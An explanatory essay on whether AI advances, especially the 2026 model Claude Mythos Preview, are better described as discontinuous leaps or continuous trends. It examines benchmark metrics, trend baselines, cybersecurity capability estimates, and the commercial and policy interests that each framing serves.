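# Who benefits when AI advances are framed as discontinuous or incremental

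## What does it mean to call an AI advance discontinuous or incremental?

People tend to describe a new result in artificial intelligence (AI) either as a break with the past or as the next step in an existing trend. The choice affects what companies can sell, which rules legislators think they need, which dangers researchers study, and who pays for the work. People often describe the same event both ways, as they did in spring 2026 with the model Claude Mythos Preview.

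Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The system card, the model's technical report, called it "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". With little human steering, the model could find unknown flaws in real software and often write working attacks on them. A month later, *How good is Mythos?* compared the model with publicly available rivals, and its findings were much less dramatic. Across the cybersecurity tests with enough data, its median estimate put Mythos Preview about three weeks ahead of the recent trend. In general ability, the model was one or two months ahead of trend.

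In June, the research group Epoch AI took an intermediate position. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at writing attacks on known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence was inconclusive on how large the advance was at finding flaws. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to earlier comparisons, some of which had used a weaker, unfinished version of the model. The June estimate for writing attacks therefore deserves more weight than the May one.

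A *discontinuity framing* presents an advance as a sudden break from the earlier trend, while a *continuity framing* presents it as one more step on an existing trend, which may be slow or fast. Both framings require choosing a *baseline trend*, the past rate of progress used to judge whether the advance is a jump. In everyday use, "incremental" suggests small steps and modest stakes, but a continuity framing implies neither. Most arguments about these framings concern *frontier models*, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, though legal and company definitions of the term differ.

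### Five properties that people run together

Someone who calls an advance "a leap" may mean that it was discontinuous, that it happened quickly, that it will eventually bring a large change, that its method is new or that it has a large effect on society. Advances are often leaps in some of these senses but not in others.

An AI advance is discontinuous if it departs from the baseline trend, either by landing above the trend line or by making the line steeper from then on. Anthropic reported that its models' rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where one starts counting, and did not know whether the faster rate would last. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, the company announced Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic figures that appear in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the Mythos numbers, place Mythos Preview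 5.8 points above the old trend line and Opus 4.7 only 1.0 above it, which is within the margin of error. This looks like a one-off leap, but the comparison isn't a clean test because the Opus models are a smaller class and Opus 4.7 came too soon to gain much from Mythos Preview.

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous, because a steep trend can still be smooth. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. Epoch AI found that the top score had climbed in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Models without that ability had been gaining 6 points a year. After December 2024, no new record-holder beat the last by much more than three points, though the total rise from about 137 in September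 2024 to about 162 in June 2026 would look like a sudden jump to someone who saw only those two scores.

The speed of the trend also changes how large a jump appears. A model 6 points above the trend line is a year ahead if the trend is 6 points a year, but only about five months ahead if the trend is 14. So the faster progress normally is, the easier it is to call a given jump ordinary. The shift from 6 to 14 points a year was itself a break in the rate of progress, so a trend can hold steady for almost two years and still have begun with an abrupt change.

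The size of the eventual change is a separate question, and it dominates arguments about *takeoff*, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expect an abrupt takeoff, in which a system crosses a threshold and then improves itself very quickly. Others expect each generation of AI to speed up work on the next by a little more than the one before. Both groups can expect the same eventual world, and the same rate of progress once AI is well past human level, but they disagree about how much warning people will get.

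A plateau doesn't show how large the next advance will be. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that computing power would keep getting cheaper during a plateau while energy supply and talent grew, so progress afterwards could be explosive. A steady build-up of inputs would then produce a sudden jump in results. No general plateau followed the essay's publication in August 2024, and reasoning models arrived a month later.

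When engineers say that something is or isn't new, they often mean its method. They usually contrast new methods with greater scale, which is usually measured by *training compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Researchers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Mythos Preview was probably bigger than the models before it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that a leaked draft announcement described a class of model larger than Opus. But *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure from outside speculation about the model, would roughly match the long-run trend in compute.

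In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed, but thought the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in its own right. Anthropic gave another cause for the gain, specific advances by its human researchers, but conceded that this was the part of its case it could least substantiate in public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from new ideas and how much from size.

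The impact on society can also jump when capability barely moves. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Willison (2026) dated one turning point to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It was the first model whose coding work Willison found to be right by default, and so the first worth using every day. Yet it scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, three points below a Google model released six days earlier. This is one person's experience, and a general index may well miss gains in coding. Still, a small gain in reliability can make a tool usable and change how someone works without producing a visible jump on an index. A year later, Willison couldn't decide whether the newest Claude model was another turning point or "just another incremental improvement".

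The same thing happens in security. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts, while Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten. *How good is Mythos?* treats this as a modest gain. It is modest when measured in steps, but an attacker who completes only 28 has not taken over the network.

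AI's effects on the world can also jump for reasons that have little to do with a jump in capability. Reports of serious software flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warned against attributing the whole increase to the new model, Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In the code library curl, which its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

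Some jumps matter very little. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend, after scores had barely moved for nearly a year. But OpenAI had audited part of the benchmark in February and found at least 82 faulty problems, many because their automatic checks rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. *How good is Mythos?* concluded that memorised answers probably explained part of the jump, though Anthropic had denied that memorisation was the main cause. However much memorisation contributed, the jump is a poor guide to how much the model had improved at programming.

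| Case | Break from the trend? | How large was the advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Record scores on the ECI, September 2024 to June 2026 | No | Very large and fast: about 26 points in 21 months |
| GPT-5 Pro on the ECI, October 2025 | No | Minor: 0.3 points above the previous record |
| Mythos Preview at writing attacks on known flaws | Yes, by about seven months | Large: software makers would probably have to patch much faster if such models became widely available |
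| Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified | Yes, by about ten months | Minor or unclear: many of the problems were faulty |

### Framing and lying

The term "framing" comes from the social sciences. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting parts of a subject and making them "more salient", which means easier to notice and remember. The selection favours a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do. The announcement of Mythos Preview fits this definition closely. In it, the problem was that attackers might soon outpace defenders, and the cause was a new class of model. This made general release look irresponsible, and the remedy was to give defenders a head start. Someone who saw the model as continuing a trend would more naturally ask why software makers hadn't begun patching faster a year earlier.

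Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. 72% chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky described the same option to a second group, just as accurately, as one under which 400 people would die, and only 22% chose it.

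A speaker can frame an advance without lying, by choosing which true statements to include. "No other frontier model had completed this simulation" and "the previous model got through 28 of the 32 steps" are both true of the 32-step test, but a reader who gets only the first will imagine a bigger leap than a reader who gets both. What the speaker leaves out matters as much as what they include, and Entman notes that people make these choices unconsciously as well as consciously.

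Plain overstatement is different from framing, and more serious. The careers charity 80,000 Hours described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". After the 32-step test, the AI Security Institute confirmed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These descriptions disagree about the facts, and more testing can show which is closer to the truth.

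### What counts as a benefit

A framing benefits someone when it leaves them better off in a way that an outsider can demonstrate. The benefit may be money from customers or investors, research funding, or freedom from a rule that would otherwise apply. It may also be attention or authority, such as when officials start to treat a company or a campaign group as the natural source of advice. People can benefit from a framing they didn't put forward. For example, if analysts call Mythos Preview an ordinary step, rivals with similar scores gain.

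Such an effect is hard to demonstrate. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience. A customer who pays for a strong new model may be paying for what it can do, and would have paid as much if it had been described less dramatically. Crediting the framing requires some reason to think that the money or the exemption would not have come without it.

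A company can benefit from describing an advance as discontinuous without having chosen the description for that purpose. Anthropic first called Mythos "a step change" in March 2026, when Fortune magazine asked about close to 3,000 unpublished files that a mistake in the company's publishing system had exposed. Anthropic benefited from the attention that followed, but had not chosen its timing. It had already used strong language, however, in a leaked draft that called the model "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". Nolan reported that the files also included plans for an invitation-only retreat where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities, part of a drive to sell to large corporate customers. There is good evidence that Anthropic wanted corporate sales, but much less that it chose the phrase "step change" to get them.

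The stock market listing raises the same difficulty. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. If talk of a step change made investors keener, Anthropic benefited whether or not anyone there had planned it. The timing alone can't show that someone did. That would take evidence of what people at the company were thinking, such as an internal message that ties the wording to the share sale.

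## Can the same advance honestly be described both ways?

The same advance can often honestly be described both ways. Whether the data show a jump or gradual progress depends on the metric, baseline trend and period chosen, and sensible people choose these differently. There are limits, though. Some accounts of Claude Mythos Preview that fitted the evidence in April 2026 no longer fitted it in June.

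### The metric

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. The first model gets 10% of steps wrong, and each new generation halves the error rate. If mistakes are independent, a model with error rate *e* finishes the task with probability (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰.

| Generation | Errors per step | Success on the 100-step task | Longest task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
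| 2 | 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 3 | 2.5% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 4 | 1.25% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 5 | 0.625% | 53% | 111 steps |

The model's error rate per step falls by the same proportion four times in a row, but the model finishes almost no tasks for two generations before its completion rate rises sharply. The length of task it can complete half the time doubles with each generation. Those lengths form a steepening curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

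Each of these metrics is a fair way to describe the advance. A customer who needs the whole task done is right to care about the rise from 8% to 53%. Someone forecasting the next model is better off with the error rate, because 100 attempts at the whole task would probably produce no successes for the first generation and at most one for the second.

The UK AI Security Institute's test of a 32-step attack showed a similar effect. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the share of attempts that finished the whole attack rose from none to three in ten.

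The choice of units can also make the same advance look large or small. METR, a research non-profit, rates models by *time horizon*: how long human experts need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, predicted a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. It based this on the close past relationship between time horizon and Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Mythos Preview's predicted time horizon is about twice as long, but the two models are less than five points apart on the index, or about four months of Anthropic's usual progress. METR's tests could hardly confirm the prediction, since their longest task took 30 hours.

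### The dispute over emergent abilities

The field's best-known argument about jumps depended on this kind of calculation. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and argued that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic with three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If Wei and colleagues were right, dangerous abilities could also appear unpredictably as models grew.

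Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced most of the sudden jumps in ability. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps involved one of two all-or-nothing metrics. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for getting some digits right, the improvement became gradual. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them more harshly.

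Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that exact-match scoring could make steady gains look like a leap. They doubted that scoring was the full explanation, because some classification tasks also showed sudden jumps, and a one-word answer leaves no room for errors to accumulate.

A 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, complicates the choice between a real leap and an artefact of scoring. The researchers trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs split into those that learned the skill and those that didn't, and the share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A laboratory that trains only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden leap, which would be real for that model even though the odds of it had been improving all along.

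The 100-step example assumes that mistakes are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, tested this assumption and found it false. A model made more errors when its input included its own earlier errors. Using a larger model didn't fix this, but letting the model reason before answering helped. A new method can therefore make long tasks feasible faster than single-step scores would suggest. So the choice of metric is a good first guess at the cause of a sudden jump in scores, but it isn't always the right one.

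### The baseline trend

Judging the size of a jump requires a unit. AI Impacts (2019), a research group that looked to older technologies for hints about AI, measured jumps in years of earlier progress. It took the amount by which a new result beat the trend and divided it by the trend's yearly gain. It called a jump "substantial" at ten years and "large" at a hundred. If a field stands still for a century and then makes all the missing progress at once, that doesn't count as a jump, because the new result is only back on the old trend.

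AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) covers 37 technological trends. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, produced large jumps that were clear even allowing for doubt about the trend. Another five produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* uses a looser count and finds 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events. The group mostly investigated cases that already looked discontinuous, so we can't infer from these counts that a quarter of all technologies make large jumps.

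The looser count is so much higher partly because many trends rest on few or scattered data points. When a new result departs from such a trend, the trend may simply have been poorly estimated. The count also depends on which curve one assumes. If one assumes linear or exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876, each equal to ten to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. A hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper ever faster, can fit the same data without any of those jumps.

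No recent AI model meets AI Impacts' standard for a substantial jump, which is ten years of progress at once. The record on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, so a substantial jump would have to be 140 points. LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, scores 96, and Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, scores 162. The difference is 66 points, less than half of what the standard requires. One could conclude that AI progress has been continuous, or equally that ten years is too long a unit to be useful in a field that moves this fast. The speed of the field is why people who argue about AI models usually count in months.

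Measuring an advance in months ahead of trend still depends on which trend is used, and estimates of the trend can change while people are still arguing about the advance. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length, in human working time, of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A model that could handle tasks six times as long as the best model could a year earlier would be on trend by the February estimate but almost nine months ahead by the November one.

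### The time window

A chart of record ECI scores shows a straight line if it starts in September 2024, but has a bend if it starts in March 2023. GPT-4 scored 126.2 that March, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus had raised the record by only 0.3 points. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 6.6 points more than the best model before it. At the old pace of 6 points a year, that was over a year's progress in one release. By December the record was 142.7. A writer could honestly have said in February 2024 that progress had stalled, and ten months later that it had exploded.

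Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the apparent acceleration was real or depended on where the trend lines were drawn. The researchers fitted eight candidate curves to earlier results on four metrics and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The broad conclusion held under four ways of choosing the data points.

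That is good evidence of a speed-up, and harsh scoring can't easily explain it. The time horizon, for instance, was analysed on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The evidence for a sudden break is weaker. On any single metric, several smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well as the two lines, so the data can't show whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually. The label "reasoning" is also imprecise, because companies were making several changes over the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

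The fourth metric, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the other three metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest. The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 is well supported for those two fields, but these metrics can't show whether it is true of work that is harder to check, such as legal advice.

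### How far ahead was Mythos Preview in general ability?

Estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend range from three weeks to seven months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the announcement on April 7, gave no figure in months.

| Who estimated it | What they measured | Baseline | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, later in April | General ability | Anthropic's earlier models | About 5 |
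| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability | Anthropic's earlier models | 5 to 7 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability | All companies' models | 1 to 2 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cybersecurity | All companies' models | 0.75 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, mostly writing attacks | All companies' models | 7 (range 3 to 13) |

The system card gave a *slope ratio* instead. Anthropic used its own version of the ECI, which draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and fitted a straight line to the scores of its record-setting models up to a chosen point. It fitted a second line from that point to Mythos Preview and divided the second slope by the first. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the lines rose by 15.5 and 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the break to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) changed the slopes to 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

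Arithmetic explains most of that range. Suppose a model lands *J* months ahead of a steady trend, and the second line starts *T* months earlier, from a model that was on trend. The company has made *T* + *J* months of progress in *T* months, so the slope ratio is 1 + *J*/*T*. For a model five months ahead, the ratio is 3.5 over two months, roughly the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It is 2.1 over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, and would be 1.4 over a full year. The same jump can therefore be reported as a speed-up of 250% or 40%, and the largest figures mainly reflect how recently Anthropic had released its previous model.

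The lead of 5.8 points that Anthropic reported alongside Opus 4.7 is more reliable. It is based on a trend line through eight earlier models that rises by 13.6 points a year, so the lead is worth 0.43 of a year, or about five months. The trend was about two points a year steeper in the first version, perhaps because Anthropic had fixed its scale to the wrong one of two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an error that *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* pointed out. An error like that stretches every gap on the scale by the same factor, so it changes the points but not the slope ratio or the lead in months.

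The five months are still uncertain. Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to test Mythos Preview properly, and it warned that another equally reasonable selection could raise or lower the score.

The larger disagreement is over the baseline. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models, which had not been leading the field. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 a month later. So part of Anthropic's leap was catching up. *How good is Mythos?* estimated that Mythos Preview would score between 160.4 and 161.5 on the public index. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it scored 161.7.

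In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz thought it was right to compare Claude models only with each other. That comparison is better for judging whether Anthropic had changed what it was doing. A government that wants to know whether AI in general is ahead of schedule should compare models from all developers, and by that measure Anthropic's lead was small.

Mythos Preview's lead was only one or two months, so it depends on which dates one uses. *How good is Mythos?* dated Mythos Preview by its announcement and every other model by its general release, and conceded that this was unfair to the others. The public didn't get a Mythos-class model until June 9, two months after the announcement, and counting from then erases the lead. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, and counting from that date adds six weeks to the lead.

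### Did progress stay faster afterwards?

In April nobody could tell whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of faster progress, and the slope ratio can't distinguish the two. The difference matters because Anthropic had introduced the ratio to look for signs that AI was speeding up its own development, which could make each generation arrive sooner than the last.

Anthropic argued that this had not happened. Its technical staff estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI help, though these were quick impressions and are weak evidence on their own. Because testing new ideas also takes computing power, Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take productivity gains roughly ten times larger. Staff had also made early claims that the model had produced major research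 results by itself. On inspection, in some of these cases the model had carefully carried out a plan that a person had specified.

The next model in the class, Claude Mythos 5, was a better test of whether gains were compounding. If they were, the model, released on June 9, should have pulled further away from the old trend. It scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, the expected gain over nine weeks was about 2.4 points, which matches the actual gain. Anthropic concluded that progress was continuing at its earlier rate, "simply shifted up" by the Mythos Preview jump. METR, which tested an early version, also found the advance roughly on trend.

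One model can't prove much, especially with an error range of about eight points, but it made one of two claims that had looked equally good in April less plausible. In June, the evidence still fitted the claim that Anthropic had jumped about five months ahead of its own trend, while the claim that Anthropic was now progressing four times as fast had lost most of its support.

### Why do the cybersecurity estimates differ so much?

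The three-week and seven-month figures refer to slightly different things. One difference is that AISI was among the early testers, who had an unfinished version of the model. When AISI tested the version that Anthropic gave its partners, the model finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

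The tests differed as well. *How good is Mythos?* described CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known software flaws, as the best evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% to GPT-5.5's 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI suspected that the benchmark was saturated. Its instructions don't make clear that a model must use one particular flaw, and leading models succeed more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. If so, the remaining failures reflect the unclear instructions more than the models' abilities, and two very unequal models could score similarly.

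Newer, harder benchmarks separated the models. Much of Epoch AI's seven-month estimate comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On a third benchmark, CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs, against 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks later. The three-week estimate was a fair reading of the scores available in early May, but many of those scores came from the weaker version or from tests where scores were already near the maximum.

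Even the seven-month lead may not be a break unique to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the same trend, with a range of one to five. Two companies beat the trend within weeks of each other, so the trend itself may be speeding up. Both models also exceeded AISI's doubling estimates, and AISI couldn't say whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's test, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so the test couldn't show how long a task would have to be before the model failed.

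### What could small models already do?

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort of the security firm AISLE asked how much of Mythos Preview's work cheap models could already have done, while other testers asked how well Mythos Preview itself did. AISLE isolated the relevant code for two of the flaws highlighted in Anthropic's announcement, added some background and gave it to eight mostly small models. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), spotted the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

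The models' rankings changed from task to task. The model that solved the OpenBSD problem failed an easy exercise in recognising harmless code, though smaller models passed it. Fort concluded that a company's advantage in this field comes from the system that chooses which code to examine and checks the results, rather than from the model itself.

One objection is that AISLE had already done much of the hard part. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to find a weakness in a whole program, whereas AISLE gave models only the few relevant lines, and its question about the OpenBSD flaw also hinted at where to look. Semgrep, another company that sells code-checking tools, gave several models, including Opus 4.6, the right files without the hints, and none found either flaw. Fort acknowledged that AISLE's experiments didn't show that small models could find and exploit such flaws unaided, though people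 who cited the results often left that out.

A second objection came from a reader who gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code and found that it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. All six flagged the faulty code every time, but only one was right every time about the repaired code, and three were wrong every time. For those three, the perfect score on the faulty code may reflect little more than a tendency to report a flaw whether or not there is one. False alarms matter because people have to check every report, so Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview raised fewer of them than earlier models is more important than it sounds.

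AISLE sells a rival approach, a system that can use any company's models to find and repair flaws, so it gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Its best evidence for this comes from the full product, not the small-model test. After the maintainers of curl fixed the one flaw that Mythos Preview found in their code, AISLE reported six more. The firm also published the full transcripts of its experiments and, two days after Anthropic's announcement, added the unflattering results on repaired code. These disclosures made it much easier for others to see where the original comparison was weak.

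## What do AI companies gain from each framing?

AI companies benefit from both framings and sometimes use both in the same document. Calling a model a leap helps a company sell it and explain why only some people may use it. Calling it the next step in a steady trend suggests to investors that growth will continue, and supports the argument that releasing the last model has prepared the company to release the next one safely. Some of these benefits are fairly easy to document, especially in recruitment. The popular theory that companies warn of catastrophe to help sell their products has much less support.

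### Which framing suits which audience?

Customers who already have a working AI system need a reason to pay more for the next one. ShareCompare (2026) reported that plans leaked in March 2026 priced Mythos Preview above Opus. A "step change" justifies a higher price better than a modest gain does. But large customers also value continuity. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive told the podcaster Patel that big companies adopt even a tool that any programmer can easily set up many months after start-ups do, because it has to get past their lawyers and security settings. A buyer halfway through that process probably doesn't want to hear that the technology has completely changed.

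Describing AI progress as a steady curve is more useful with investors. In the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion, so it needs investors to believe that growth will continue. If demand falls short, Anthropic will be paying for idle machines. An investor who expects AI to advance in unpredictable leaps can't easily judge whether $750 billion is too much.

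Companies benefit most clearly from talking about danger when they recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an interest in making this claim, but one of Anthropic's critics supports it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, had joined earlier that year because of the company's safety reputation, according to The State of AI. That reputation depends on people thinking AI is dangerous, though they needn't think the danger will arrive suddenly.

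A company that wants few new rules does better to frame an advance as incremental, because existing law seems good enough for a new version of a familiar product, while one that wants officials to ask its advice does better to call the advance a leap. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos Preview before launching Project Glasswing. Soon afterwards, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* noted reports that Trump administration officials were urging Wall Street banks to test the model, even though the government was fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its AI. Few companies get such a recommendation, but the banks had good reason to test a model that could find flaws in their software, however Anthropic described it.

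In court, the same warning can help or hurt a company depending on who is suing. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious risk when it sold them shares, so a company has a strong reason to list possible disasters in its prospectus. But someone harmed by an AI system could use that list as evidence that the company foresaw the harm. OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that, according to Platformer, would protect AI companies from liability for serious harm unless they caused it "recklessly or intentionally", provided that they published safety reports. A defendant under such a law would rather attribute the harm to an unpredictable jump in AI capabilities than to a trend its executives had described for years.

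AI companies tend to play down their rivals' leaps. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing the launch to building a bomb and then selling a shelter for $100 million. If the figure referred to Glasswing, it was misleading, because Anthropic had offered its partners $100 million in free usage. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, was blunter in a memo to staff, describing Anthropic's story as "built on fear, restriction" and a belief that a small elite should control AI.

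Developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, have even more reason to prefer a continuity framing. If the best closed model is only a few months ahead, a cheaper open one is good value and restricting access to the closed one achieves little. The security expert Alex Stamos told Platformer that open-weight models might catch up in finding software flaws in about six months. But Stamos thought this made Glasswing more urgent, because criminals would soon have the same abilities.

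### How OpenAI's framing changed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company held back the full model, citing possible misuse, and gave a few news outlets a demonstration version. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and, after some months, the full model.

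Six years later, in March 2025, OpenAI's statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, attributed this caution to a view the company no longer held. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. It now expected the first AGI to be just one in a series of increasingly useful systems.

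This change of view led OpenAI to conclude that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI will arrive in one jump, today's systems can't teach us much about it, and the most we can do is practise by treating them with great caution. If progress is continuous, today's system resembles the next one, so releasing it lets us learn from its real-world use how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*, releasing successive models to learn from each.

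The conclusion suits a company that makes money by releasing models, but it could still be correct. Its weakest point is the assumption that each model resembles the one before. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes small, and doubted that all of OpenAI's releases would fit that description. He had reason for doubt, because OpenAI had released the first reasoning models only six months earlier, and progress in programming and mathematics had sped up. In the post, OpenAI itself called these models a "new paradigm" and admitted that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

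Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, liked most of the post but objected to its account of the release. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so the launch was an example of iterative deployment. Brundage said that none of that caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

Brundage was more worried that if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, anyone who wants to hold back a later model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, went further and called the post part of OpenAI's wider push to minimise government oversight.

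Brundage's account of the history is more convincing because he was closely involved in the decision, the staged release fits it, and OpenAI offered no evidence about what its staff had believed in 2019. The complaint about the burden of proof is only partly fair, because OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might restrict some future models to trusted users.

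It's hard to show that OpenAI released anything because of its new framing, since it had already been releasing models widely for years. But it gained a principled defence of that practice. The following month, it used a similar idea to justify releasing GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model.

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist instead expected the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", with AI increasingly driving its own development (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). Pachocki still attributed the jumps to a steady cause, the growth of computing power, and treated new algorithms largely as discoveries that this growth made possible.

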